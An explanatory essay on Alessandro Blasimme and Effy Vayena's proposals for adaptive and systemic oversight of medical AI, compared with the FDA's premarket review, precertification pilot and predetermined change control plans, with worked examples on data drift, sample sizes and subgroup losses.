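# Alessandro Blasimme's case for adaptive and anticipatory governance of medical AI

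## Why self-updating medical software strains one-time approval: the argument of 2018

In adaptive governance of medical AI, several bodies share oversight and revise the rules at planned intervals as evidence accumulates. Anticipatory governance uses foresight and public engagement to shape a technology while people can still change it. Both depart from one-time approval, where a regulator examines a product closely before sale and much less closely afterwards. Alessandro Blasimme, who argues for both kinds of governance, is a Senior Scientist and Lecturer in Bioethics at ETH Zurich's Health Ethics and Policy Lab, according to an event profile, SNF Nostos' *Alessandro Blasimme*. He studies the ethical and policy problems of biomedical innovation and digital health, mostly with Effy Vayena of the same laboratory.

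Vayena, Blasimme and Cohen made an early version of the argument in *Machine learning in medicine*, published in the journal PLOS Medicine in November 2018. They surveyed the ethical problems of medical software that learns from data, including privacy, bias, opacity and legal liability. They also argued that software able to update itself would not fit the way regulators approve medical products.

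### How developers build a device and how a regulator reviews it

Vayena and colleagues imagined a device that predicts a tumour's genetic mutations from images of microscope slides alone. Doctors could use the prediction to judge a patient's outlook or decide whether a targeted drug is suitable. A company would market the device to places without genetic testing, where pathologists would share their images through a cloud platform. Users would not know which image features the software associates with a mutation, or what biology explains the association.

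To build such a device, developers would collect slides from tumours whose mutations a laboratory had already identified. A training program would then adjust the model's internal numbers to make its predictions match the known answers as closely as possible. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its glossary of AI terms, divides the data into three sets. Developers fit the model on training data, compare a few candidate versions on tuning data, and measure the finished model on test data that played no part in building it. This separation guards against overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training examples and then does badly on new patients.

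The two main figures from testing are sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the software flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software does not flag. Many models produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as positive. A lower threshold detects more cases but also causes more false alarms.

Before a company may sell such a device in the United States, the FDA normally conducts a premarket review of its safety and effectiveness, with stricter requirements for riskier devices. The Congressional Research Service describes three routes in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). For a moderate-risk device, the maker usually files a 510(k) notification, which must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A novel device of low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification.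 High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must produce clinical evidence. By its own count, the FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, most of them through the 510(k) route.

After a device goes on sale, the FDA still requires its maker to report adverse events. This is one form of postmarket monitoring, which means collecting and acting on evidence about a product's performance and harms in use. But the system as a whole evaluates a device at one point in time, on the expectation that it will stay largely the same. When a maker wants to change the device, the FDA generally requires a further submission.

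### Locked and adaptive algorithms

Much medical AI fits that expectation better than the phrase "machine learning" suggests, because it uses locked algorithms, which give the same output for the same input until their maker releases a new version. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning from new data once doctors are using it, so the same slide could produce different answers in March and June. *How FDA Regulates Artificial Intelligence in Medical Products*, from the Pew Charitable Trusts, describes hazards in both types. An adaptive algorithm may keep pace with changes in medical practice, but it may also absorb biased practices or become less accurate for small groups of patients.

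A locked algorithm can also lose accuracy, because the patients and equipment around it change. The FDA calls this data drift. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found it when they ran a fixed version of Google's mammography software alongside ordinary screening at 12 London sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its recall threshold using images from 2016. In roughly the first two weeks of the 2023 deployment, the software flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The software still ranked cancers above healthy cases as well as before, but the threshold no longer suited the images. After the team adjusted it, the software's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

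Equipment alone can do this. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected data on 498 British mammography systems and found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of the manufacturer's workstation software, with further differences in image processing and X-ray dose. They also cite an earlier study in which an AI system recalled several times as many women after an image-processing upgrade that the human eye could hardly detect.

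### The argument about updates

Vayena and colleagues argue that because learning software can in principle improve with each use, it produces a stream of real-time updates that "cannot possibly be tested individually in clinical trials" or assessed on a health regulator's usual timetable. They conclude that regulators must develop standard procedures, including effective postmarket monitoring, by which developers openly document how their software evolves.

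Vayena and colleagues leave open whether the slide-reading device is adaptive. If it were, the FDA would see a sensitivity figure for one version at premarket review, but six months later pathologists would be using another, so the figure would no longer describe the software in use. A documented version history would at least let a hospital or regulator establish which version had read a patient's slide and whether accuracy had changed since. It would help less in clinics that cannot do genetic testing, where the device is most attractive. They have no independent result to check the prediction against, so errors could go unnoticed for a long time.

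Vayena and colleagues would keep premarket review and add monitoring to it. They ask for "modernized regulatory approval", in the form of new guidance, and discuss validating such software in prospective studies and randomized trials. But their article is a short perspective, and they did not test the proposal. They also did not specify who should do the monitoring, who should pay for it, or how large a change should send a product back to the regulator.

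The appeal to clinical trials also fits American practice only loosely. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, where makers must show equivalence to an earlier device and provide performance testing, but don't need the clinical evidence required for premarket approval. For these products, the regulator's timetable is a more serious obstacle than clinical trials.

A larger difficulty is that hardly any self-updating medical software was on sale. The FDA noted in a 2019 discussion paper that the AI devices it had cleared or approved so far typically used locked algorithms, and Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that AI devices on the market were still locked. A sceptic could argue that regulators need no new machinery if they keep clearing only locked algorithms, which would avoid the problem of self-updating software but not that of a screening service whose threshold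 stops working when the scanners change. The case for postmarket monitoring therefore still holds, though data drift supports it better than the updates that Vayena and colleagues stressed.

### How many patients an update would need

An illustrative calculation, which is not in the 2018 article, gives a sense of scale. Suppose that a device detects about 90% of cases, and a regulator wants to know its sensitivity to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of patients is

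n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected sensitivity (0.90), d is the margin of error (0.03), and 1.96 is the multiplier that corresponds to 95% confidence. The answer is 384.2, which rounds up to 385 patients. All of them must have the disease, since sensitivity concerns nobody else. If 5% of the people tested have it, the study needs about 7,700 participants to find 385 patients. A company that released an update every month, and tested each one on fresh participants, would need about 92,000 people a year for a single product.

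Screening is even harder, because few of the people screened are ill. Kelly and colleagues had 73 screen-detected cancers among the 9,266 cases in their London deployment, or 0.8%. At that rate, finding 385 cancers would require screening about 49,000 women. With only 73 cancers, a sensitivity of 90% can be estimated only to within about 7 percentage points. Postmarket monitoring has the same problem. Kelly and colleagues could see within two weeks that the recall rate was too high, because calculating it doesn't require knowing who has cancer. But they needed 39 months of follow-up in the retrospective part of their study to count the cancers that readers had missed.

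So full testing on new patients is impractical for frequent updates, and when software changes with every use, it is hard to say which version a trial would be testing. Developers can still test a new version on stored cases. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, running two versions of a commercial mammography product on 117,709 examinations from the Norwegian screening programme. The older version gave its highest risk score to 642 of the 737 cancers that screening had detected, and the newer one to 689, with 58 cancers moving into the top category and 11 dropping out of it. The newer version showed no gain on the 200 cancers found between screening rounds, of which 23 moved up and 24 moved down.

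Comparing two versions on the same archived cases generally takes fewer patients than testing each version on new cases, and nobody has to be recruited. But if developers look at the result, adjust the software and try again on the same cases, they gradually turn the test set into tuning data, and a rising score may reflect the peculiarities of those cases. Archives also become outdated, and the Norwegian mammograms, which date from 2009 to 2018 and all come from one model of machine, cannot be used to test how the new version performs with newer equipment.

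### The precertification pilot

Vayena and colleagues suggested that the FDA could address bias in training data by building on the software precertification pilot it was then running. The pilot had five criteria of excellence, and one of them, quality, could also cover the risk of such bias. They described two sources of bias. Medical records can be wrong about who is ill, as with the entrenched overdiagnosis of schizophrenia in African Americans. Data can also contain too few members of some group, so that an algorithm trained mostly on older white men predicts poorly for younger black women.

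In *Developing a Software Precertification Program* (2018), the working model that Vayena and colleagues cited, the FDA proposed to appraise companies, so their description of the pilot as a way to assess software under development was not quite right. A firm would have to demonstrate excellence in product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and "proactive culture". Its lower-risk software could then skip premarket review and its higher-risk software would get a faster one, and in return the firm would monitor how its products performed in use. The FDA started from a worry close to that of Vayena and colleagues, that software developers modify their products every few weeks to months, whereas hardware makers do so every few months to years.

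The difference between appraising a company and appraising a product matters for the suggestion about bias. An appraiser can ask whether a firm has a sound procedure for checking its data, but a general appraisal of the firm could easily miss that the slides used to develop a particular device came from too narrow a range of patients.

The pilot ran from July 2017 to September 2022 with nine companies and ended with a final report, the FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022). The FDA had to confine formal use of the approach to De Novo submissions, which left it with few devices to study. Any special controls it wrote for a participant's device would also have bound every other manufacturer with an equivalent product. The agency could not demand information beyond what the law already required, and it struggled to put what the companies volunteered into a common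 form. All the devices still went through ordinary review.

The FDA concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities" and that a new model would require legislation. During the pilot, the Pew Charitable Trusts had noted that some members of Congress doubted its legal basis. The FDA also found that appraising a company could not replace device-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. This supports the view of Vayena and colleagues that monitoring should supplement premarket review, and counts against replacing that review with trust in a manufacturer. The pilot produced little evidence on whether postmarket monitoring catches failing software in time.

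Whether the FDA needs new legal powers is still an open question. Some stakeholders consider its existing authority sufficient, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress has nonetheless required the agency to report, within 90 days of the passage of its 2026 appropriations, on any legal changes it needs to oversee the performance and safety of AI devices after deployment.

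## Systemic oversight: six principles and their extension to clinical AI, 2018 to 2022

In *Health Research with Big Data*, Vayena and Blasimme (2018) proposed systemic oversight, which continues after approval. The proposal was broader than the call for monitoring of self-updating software that they and a third author published some months later, also in 2018. They wrote it for research that combines large amounts of personal data, not for medical devices, and started from the weakness of informed consent.

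People who give a blood sample or a health record to a research collection usually agree before anyone knows which later studies will use it. In the United States and Europe, researchers can generally reuse stored samples and data without asking again if the identifying details have been removed. Consent does even less for data from phones, loyalty cards and social media, which people produce for other purposes. Vayena and Blasimme wanted to keep and improve consent, and to add oversight that would make up for what consent no longer does.

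*Systemic Oversight*, a shorter account by Blasimme and Vayena for a Harvard law blog, describes a hypothetical trial of diet and ageing. The trial would follow thousands of people for years, perhaps decades, and collect data on their health, habits and social lives from wearable sensors, phones and smart appliances. An ethics committee that approved it at the start would be judging uses of the data that nobody had yet thought of.

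### Two sources: natural resources and finance

In *Towards Adaptive Governance in Big Data Health Research*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, Blasimme and Vayena (2021) trace the framework partly to adaptive governance, which environmental scholars developed for managing natural resources under uncertainty.

In a fishery, for example, nobody knows exactly how many fish there are, so the authorities set a quota, collect evidence on the catch, and revise the quota on a date fixed in advance. A ministry, regional councils and fishing cooperatives each have some authority (polycentricity). Their duties partly overlap, so one may notice a decline that another has missed (redundancy). They also learn by watching what the others try (social learning). Blasimme and Vayena's example from bioethics is French law, which requires periodic nationwide public consultations on the subject.

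The other source is principles-based regulation, which emerged in the 1990s as financial services expanded. A regulator such as the UK's Financial Services Authority stated broad principles, added guidance, and let firms work out how to comply. Firms could experiment, and the regulator did not have to write a rule for every new product.

Blasimme and Vayena thought the combination suited health research with big data because its methods change unpredictably, no single body regulates it, and newcomers such as technology companies do not share the habits of medical research. Unlike the financial model, however, their version has no single regulator that expects firms to comply.

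### The six principles

The 2018 paper groups the principles in pairs, each for a different problem. Adaptivity and flexibility address uncertainty about what data researchers will use and how. Adaptivity is the capacity to devise oversight for new kinds of data, such as location data or credit-card records, as they enter health research. Flexibility means judging data by how they are actually used rather than where they come from. Rules often protect genetic data more strictly than public social media posts, but mining those posts for signs of illness may create risks that would not be expected from their source.

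The principles of monitoring and responsiveness address the risks of data that stay in use for a long time. Each analysis produces more data, which others may reuse years later, so Vayena and Blasimme want monitoring for new threats to privacy and new forms of discrimination to continue after a committee has approved a study. Responsiveness means acting on the findings to prevent harm, and containing or compensating for any harm that still occurs. A breach of privacy cannot be undone, so an institution has to plan its response beforehand. The 2021 chapter gives the example of European data protection law, which requires notification within 72 hours of detecting a breach.

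Reflexivity and inclusiveness deal with what one person's data reveal about others. Genetic data carry information about relatives, and a postcode can indicate ethnic background. Reflexivity means critically examining how researchers sort people into groups, including their assumptions and the effects on those groups. Inclusiveness means involving the people affected, especially those research has tended to leave out, early enough to expose a harmful bias before developers build it into their tools.

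The framework is also called AFIRRM, after the initials of its six principles. None of the principles prescribes a particular committee or procedure. Vayena and Blasimme wrote in 2018 that putting them into practice would have "numerous procedural implications, which we do not discuss here".

### From research data to clinical AI

Blasimme and Vayena (2019) extended the principles to AI in *The Ethics of AI in Biomedical Research, Patient Care and Public Health*, which appeared as a preprint in April 2019 and as a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* in 2020. They argue in the abstract that current regulatory and ethical frameworks cannot deal sufficiently with the problems of medical AI, and they make separate proposals for research, patient care and public health. In research, ethics committees would examine the scientific and social merits of AI projects, which would require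 new kinds of members, such as social scientists. In patient care, where Blasimme and Vayena consider clinical validation crucial, hospitals could set up "clinical AI oversight bodies" to advise their administrators. In public health, AI makes it possible to aim surveillance and health promotion at much smaller groups, and the authorities would have to negotiate this with the communities concerned.

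The hospital body is the most concrete of these ideas, and the London mammography study described earlier shows what it could contribute. A national regulator reviewing the software before sale could hardly have foreseen that the threshold would not suit the images at those sites, but people who compared recall rates there soon noticed the mismatch. A hospital body could make that comparison routinely. If it can only advise, however, administrators still decide whether to switch the software off, and they may also have decided to buy it.

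Vayena and Blasimme returned to the subject in *A Systemic Approach to the Oversight of Machine Learning Clinical Translation* (2022), a three-page commentary in the *American Journal of Bioethics*. Clinical translation is the passage from a trained model to use in care. In the same issue, Melissa McCradden and colleagues proposed testing such models in three phases, first on past records, then silently on current patients without influencing their treatment, and finally in a study of whether the model improves patients' health. Another commentary, *Broadening the Ethical Scope* by Levi, Bernstein and Waeiss (2022), describes McCradden's central claim as the view that hospitals can adapt the existing system of research ethics oversight to machine learning. The London deployment was in effect a silent phase, and it exposed the faulty threshold before any woman was recalled because of it. Images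 and equipment keep changing after phased testing ends, and systemic oversight, as Vayena and Blasimme defined it in 2018, is not limited to any phase.

The principles need some rewriting to fit a medical device. In the 2018 paper, monitoring means watching for harm to research participants through their data, but for a diagnostic device it mainly means checking whether the answers are right. A hospital could protect its patients' privacy perfectly and still fail to notice that its software was missing cancers. Responsiveness also changes, because nobody can undo a breach of privacy, but doctors can sometimes correct a wrong reading in time if the hospital has recorded which version of the software read which scan. Flexibility carries over more easily, since a program that only sorts the reading queue needs less scrutiny than the same program deciding which women to recall.

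### Who makes anyone comply

At the end of the 2021 chapter, Blasimme and Vayena ask why ethics committees, data controllers and companies would adopt the six principles if no central regulator has authority over everyone involved. They concede that the question "does not have a straightforward answer", but reply that they have designed an adaptable model that serves aims the parties share, and that they are promoting it to regulators and research organizations. They expect different bodies to adopt it at different times. A coordinated system would emerge all at once only if a central regulator had the power and the will to create it, and they saw no sign of one. They think a coherent system can still develop with many centres of authority.

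They also say that the principles are not self-regulation, because existing law still applies. But they assume that organizations will act on the principles in good faith. This reasonably describes how good practice spreads among institutions that already want it, such as a university biobank that depends on donors' trust, but it gives little reason to expect much from a company that would lose sales by publishing its product's errors.

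The financial precedent isn't encouraging either. Principles-based regulation lost favour in Britain after the 2008 financial crisis, even though banks had a supervisor that could fine them. The chapter cites a 2010 paper called *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*.

In the blog account, Blasimme and Vayena compare systemic oversight, more hopefully, to the Belmont Report of 1978, in which a US national commission set out ethical principles for research on human subjects. They say that systemic oversight need not become a set of binding norms, and hope that it will bring similar benefits if institutions turn it into stable practices. But they also say that researchers knew what to do once the Belmont principles had been "translated into regulatory standards". The comparison therefore suggests that someone with legal authority would have to adopt at least part of the framework.

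Such bodies do exist for clinical AI. The FDA can refuse to authorize a device, and a hospital can refuse to buy or use it. The 2021 answer depends on the absence of a central regulator, which is more characteristic of data research than of medical devices. The oversight gap for devices is narrower and occurs mostly after sale, in the hospital, where it may be no one's clear duty to check whether the software still works.

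Another drawback of sharing oversight among several bodies, which Vayena and Blasimme acknowledged in 2018, is that it can become hard to tell who is responsible for a decision. They proposed keeping oversight open to change by the people it affects. That may improve the rules, but it does not determine who is responsible for a missed cancer when the manufacturer, the hospital and the regulator each had part of the task. Overlapping duties can make this problem worse if each body assumes that another is watching.

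### What the evidence shows

Two empirical studies are relevant to the framework. In one, from 2020, Gille and colleagues, including Blasimme and Vayena, reviewed 69 Canadian and European biobanks, which store samples and data for research. The biobanks were in Canada and eleven European countries. Working mainly from their websites, the researchers sorted the biobanks' governance arrangements into six groups, including expert advice, external review and internal procedures. All the biobanks made some attempt to be transparent about how they were run, but none clearly indicated how it answered to its stakeholders and the public. Gille and colleagues noted that such arrangements might exist without being visible.

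In the 2021 chapter, Blasimme and Vayena write that this study showed that biobank governance was out of line with systemic oversight and that the framework can help improve accountability. The second claim goes beyond the study's evidence. Gille and colleagues drew their categories from the biobanks' own arrangements and introduced the six principles only in their discussion, as a recommendation. They did not compare biobanks that followed the principles with biobanks that did not.

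An independent team in Canada used the framework more directly. In *Governing partnerships with technology companies as part of the COVID-19 response*, Harish, Samson and colleagues (2022) examined three partnerships between health organizations and start-ups during the pandemic. One provided virtual consultations for long-term care homes, another secure messaging for hospital physicians, and the third data analysis for a public health organization. The researchers collected 210 public documents, interviewed 26 people, and matched their findings to the six principles.

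They found examples of every principle. The virtual-care company kept a register of risks and updated it throughout the project, which they counted as monitoring. The data company reduced the detail of its location and time data to protect privacy, which they counted as responsiveness. Under pressure from the pandemic, the partners replaced some formal documents with short meetings, but participants said they could not drop certain steps, including consulting the people directly affected and tracking risks. This is evidence that organizations can maintain some monitoring in an emergency.

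It is weaker evidence for the framework itself. The participants had not explicitly used the framework, and some may never have heard of it; they credited the standard methods of their own professions. Harish and colleagues also treated adaptivity and flexibility as one category, and widened reflexivity from the effects of classifying people to include unequal access to devices and the internet. If researchers can find all six principles in projects whose managers were not following them, the principles may describe competent management in general, and it is hard to say what would count as failing to apply them. All three partnerships had succeeded in reaching deployment, and most interviewees were managers or other senior staff. Including failed projects would have let the researchers check whether the principles were missing from them.

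Participants did not prioritize telling the public about their partnerships, reasoning that people were already overloaded with information during the pandemic. This finding conflicts with the framework, because Blasimme and Vayena regard public visibility as an important condition for monitoring, reflexivity and inclusive governance.

Neither study measured patient outcomes. The virtual-care partnership had set measurable goals, such as fewer avoidable transfers to hospital, but Harish and colleagues did not report whether it met them. Their study was also not specifically about AI. The two studies are evidence that people can use the six principles to describe governance, but not that following them makes care safer. A direct test would compare hospitals with and without a clinical AI oversight body and measure how quickly each detected a failing product and how many patients the failure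 affected.

### If learning from patients is research

Systemic oversight began as a framework for research and was later extended to clinical care. In *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?*, Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024) question the boundary between the two. They argue that when an adaptive algorithm learns from the patients it is used on, its use is medical research and the patients are research subjects.

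They rely on the Belmont Report's distinction between clinical practice, which aims solely at the good of an individual patient, and research, which aims at generalizable knowledge. Following McCradden and colleagues, they classify training a model on patients' data before release as research. They argue that learning after release is essentially the same process, so it should count as research too. In most cases, the patient would do just as well with a locked algorithm, because what the software learns from that patient's data mainly helps later patients.

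Sparrow and colleagues add that continuous learning gives manufacturers an interest in which patients use the product. A company might encourage doctors to use it on someone with a rare condition because that person's data are valuable for training, even where the product is not clinically indicated. Patients may also have to undergo additional tests to supply the data. The software may learn false associations, and doctors may keep trusting or distrusting it because of how an earlier version behaved.

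They make an exception for a device that learns only from one patient for that patient's benefit, such as an implant that gets better over time at predicting the patient's epileptic seizures. The exception no longer applies if the manufacturer uses what the implant has learned to improve other people's devices.

Sparrow and colleagues discuss an opposing view from Ruth Faden and colleagues, who proposed in 2013 that the need for ethical review should depend on an activity's risks and benefits, not on whether it is called research or practice. On that view, a hospital that constantly learns from its own care would not need research approval for every low-risk improvement. Sparrow and colleagues reply that the distinction still matters because a researcher's relationship to a subject differs from a doctor's relationship to a patient, regardless of risk. They concede that software trained on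 one hospital's patients to improve care at that hospital looks more like quality improvement, but they would still resist exempting adaptive algorithms as a class.

That concession matters for postmarket monitoring. When the London team lowered the recall rate by adjusting a threshold, it used data from some women to improve the software's performance on others. Few people would want full research review for each such correction, and requiring it would discourage hospitals from checking their software at all. But it is hard to draw a clear line between adjusting one threshold and retraining a whole model. The argument also applies beyond adaptive algorithms. If collecting patients' data to train a model is research, so is collecting data from hospitals to build the next version of a locked algorithm, which is how a manufacturer might well improve a product now on sale.

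The consequences for consent could be considerable. Suppose the slide-reading device from the 2018 article were adaptive, learning from every slide pathologists uploaded. Sparrow and colleagues see a strong initial case for written informed consent from each patient, although doctors often run diagnostic tests without a formal consent procedure. They accept that an ethics board might waive consent, allow oral consent, or treat agreement to the test as covering the learning. Boards would have to decide case by case until there is more experience with these systems. In *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care*, Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues (2025) start from the opposite presumption, that in many circumstances patients need not be told about AI at all. But they require specific consent when AI makes decisions instead of supporting them, or when patients' data go to a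 third party. The slide-reading device might need consent for the second reason alone, since it would send images to a company's platform.

Pooling data from many hospitals raises a harder problem, because a shared model may improve on average while worsening for some groups. Some patients would be helping to train software that becomes less accurate for people like them. Sparrow and colleagues think this very hard to justify to research subjects. They consider, as one alternative, letting a limited set of devices learn under research rules and then passing the results on to the others. Most patients would then be treated using a locked version, and only those at the learning sites would be research subjects. Regulators would still have to decide how to assess each new version.

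If adaptive algorithms were classified as research, advice to administrators from a hospital's clinical AI oversight body would no longer be enough, because a research ethics board would have to approve the learning before it began. Yet in 2018 Vayena and Blasimme found consent and initial ethics review inadequate for data-driven research. *Ethics review of big data research*, by Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues including Blasimme and Vayena, reports that specialists disagree about whether ethics committees are still suited to such research. The World Health Organization has since issued guidance on the subject, *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026). Approving a learning protocol only once would repeat the weakness of one-time device approval, so the ethics board would need continuing reports on how the software had changed and the power to suspend the learning. The hospital's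 oversight body could supply those reports, since it would be closest to the software in daily use.

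## What the FDA did: from the 2019 discussion paper to pre-agreed changes

A regulator that approves a device only once cannot examine later versions. To address this, the FDA proposed in April 2019 to review some future changes along with the device itself. It made the proposal in a discussion paper called *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, five months after Vayena, Blasimme and Cohen published their article.

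### The 2019 discussion paper

Under the existing rules, a manufacturer had to file a new submission with the FDA before releasing a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or performance. The FDA expected many changes to AI software to require one, including retraining on new data, so a manufacturer that retrained its software often would have to file repeatedly.

The FDA proposed that makers could instead file two documents with the original application. The "pre-specifications" would list the changes the maker expected to make. The algorithm change protocol would explain how the maker would collect new data, retrain the software, test it against set targets and release it to users. If a later change fell within both documents, the maker would only have to record it. Otherwise the FDA might review a revised plan or require a new submission.

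One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive-care program that sounds an alarm when a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen readings suggest instability. The maker plans to reduce false alarms without losing sensitivity. If it retrains the software and confirms the improvement on independent data, it can release the new version without further review. But if the maker finds that the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes before it begins, that would be a new claim, which the agreed tests were not designed to check, so the FDA may want to review a new plan first.

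Under the proposal, makers would also monitor how their software performed in real use. They would report to the FDA on updates and performance at intervals that depended on the device's risk and how much it was still changing. The FDA noted that new reporting mechanisms might require additional legal authority. The proposal also drew on the FDA's precertification pilot, which the agency later found impractical under existing law.

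### From proposal to law and guidance

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA some of the authority it had lacked. Under a new section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer does not need a new submission for a change that is consistent with a predetermined change control plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended. The agency issued draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024.

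The plan now has three parts. In the description of modifications, the maker lists each change and states how often it expects to update the device, whether the software will make the change automatically, and whether all copies will receive the change or only those at certain sites. The modification protocol covers data, retraining, testing and release. In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

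The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the most recent version, because performance could otherwise slip gradually. Five updates that each lost one percentage point of sensitivity might all look acceptable compared with the version before, yet leave the device five points less sensitive than the one the FDA reviewed. If a version fails its tests and the maker cannot resolve the failure, it should record the failure and not release the change. The FDA also asks makers how they will prevent developers from learning too much about reused test data, the danger described earlier with archived cases.

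The FDA became more cautious about changes to a device's intended use. In 2019 it had suggested that a plan might cover some of these changes, such as moving from identifying early signs of a disease to helping make a definitive diagnosis. Under the 2022 law, planned changes must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA adds that they should generally also stay within its indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for, because most changes to these would be hard to judge in advance.

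The guidance is not binding, but an authorized plan has legal force. If a maker departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" under federal law, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. Blasimme and Vayena's six principles have no comparable means of enforcement.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The FDA reissued the guidance as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which it lists as final. In a legal blog post, Yoo (2025) dates this version to 18 August 2025.

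A broader document on lifecycle regulation, covering the design, deployment and maintenance of AI-enabled devices, is still a draft from January 2025. The FDA put finishing it on a lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that the agency had made it a top priority for fiscal 2027.

The number of devices with change control plans is harder to establish. The FDA gives no total in its 2024 guidance, but it recommends that makers describe each plan in the device's public summary, so a researcher could count the plans from those summaries.

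There is also little sign of devices that learn continuously in use. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2019) wrote that the FDA had not yet authorized one, and in December 2024 Healthcare Dive still described AI devices on the market as locked. In guidance issued that month, the FDA said it would consider plans for automatic changes and suggested that makers limit how far such changes could go. But it named no authorized device that learns in this way, and all its examples were hypothetical. The FDA has opened a route for adaptive algorithms, but makers appear to use it mainly to release new versions of locked ones.

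### An update that helps most patients and harms some

How well a plan protects patients depends on its acceptance criteria, the results a new version must achieve before release. An overall figure is not enough, because it can improve while results for a minority group get worse. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, 100 of them from a minority group, and the device detects 90% of cases in both groups. The maker then releases an update that detects 94% of cases in the majority and 80% in the minority, which raises the overall detection rate to 92.6%.

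| Group | Patients with the disease | Detected before | Detected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 810 (90%) | 846 (94%) |
| Minority | 100 | 90 (90%) | 80 (80%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 926 (92.6%) |

The update finds 36 more cases in the majority but misses 10 more in the minority, doubling the number missed there. It would pass a rule based only on the total, but not one that also forbids a substantial loss in any group.

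In the guidance, the FDA asks makers which high-risk subgroups they need to evaluate and how they will detect changes in performance for those groups. It does not set a maximum loss of performance for any group. The maker proposes the criteria and the FDA decides whether to accept them, so the result depends on the individual review.

A subgroup rule also works only if the study includes enough patients from the subgroup. If the 385 ill people in the earlier calculation all had to come from a minority that makes up a tenth of patients, and 5% of the people tested were ill, a study that recruited at random would need about 77,000 participants. Makers can greatly reduce that number by recruiting more patients from the group, and the FDA asks whether they plan to. Without such recruitment, the group could be too small to reveal a loss, and the maker could truthfully report that it had found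 no significant one.

### How the plan compares with Blasimme's proposal

The FDA and Blasimme's group were responding to the same problem, but the documents do not show that either influenced the other. The FDA cites neither Blasimme nor Vayena in the 2019 paper or the 2024 guidance. The guidance gives three examples of articles that discuss the FDA's framework, including *The need for a system view* (2020), which Cohen, the third author of the 2018 article, co-wrote with Gerke and others.

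Under Vayena and Blasimme's principle of adaptivity, oversight itself changes, whereas under a change control plan the product changes and the agreed rules stay fixed. A fixed plan works well for problems the maker foresees. Suppose that mammography software at an American hospital recalled too many women, as happened in London. If the maker's plan included threshold adjustments at individual sites and a method for testing them, the maker could correct the fault without a new submission. Otherwise, it might have to wait for the FDA's review.

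Both approaches include monitoring, but the FDA relies heavily on the manufacturer to do it. The agency "anticipates" that makers will monitor safety and performance as they introduce changes, and asks those without a risk-based plan for monitoring real-world performance to explain why they do not need one. It proposed periodic reports in 2019 but did not make them a general requirement of plans for pre-agreed changes. A maker documents each change in its own quality system and summarizes past changes if it later needs a new submission. Blasimme and Vayena want several bodies to share the monitoring, which would give a hospital or an outside researcher a chance to find what the maker had missed.

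The FDA comes closest to the 2018 article in what it wants made public. It recommends that public summaries include the planned changes, the testing methods and the performance a new version must achieve. Makers should also update the labelling as they introduce changes, describing each change and the device's current performance. The FDA also asks how users will see which version produced a result, which a hospital would need to know to trace a faulty reading. But makers may withhold trade secrets, and patients cannot learn from a public list of planned changes how those changes turned out.

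Patients have a smaller role in the FDA's scheme than in Blasimme's. The agency consulted a patient advisory committee in October 2020 and held a workshop on transparency for patients, caregivers and providers a year later, but both meetings concerned general policy. For an individual plan, the FDA asks whether the data represent the intended patients by race, ethnicity, sex, age and severity of disease, but it does not ask makers to involve those patients in choosing the changes. In the example above, a statistician can report that detection in the minority fell from 90% to 80%, but whether any gain for other patients could justify that loss is a moral question. Under Blasimme and Vayena's principle of inclusiveness, the people affected would have a say in it.

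### Criticisms of regulating the product

Gerke and colleagues argue that regulators should assess the whole system in which people use the software. Two hospitals may run the same program and get different results because one trains its doctors better, or because doctors at the other ignore alarms that come too often. Testing the algorithm on stored images would not reveal this. Gerke and colleagues acknowledge that the change would be difficult for an agency used to regulating products. The best defence of the FDA is that it cannot assess every hospital's working practices before a device goes on sale, but can require tests with realistic users and leave local checks to hospitals. The FDA does ask in the 2024 guidance whether testing on a database is enough, or whether users need to interact with the device. Leaving local checks to hospitals works only if they carry them out, so it depends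 on something like the clinical AI oversight bodies that Blasimme and Vayena proposed.

Hatherley and Sparrow (2023) raise a different difficulty in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*. If each hospital's copy learns from its own patients, the copies may differ from one another as well as change over time. A patient could then get different answers at different hospitals, and a doctor who changed hospitals could misjudge how far to trust a familiar product. Testing would also take more patients. If testing one version takes 385 patients with the disease, testing a separate version for each of 50 hospitals would take 19,250.

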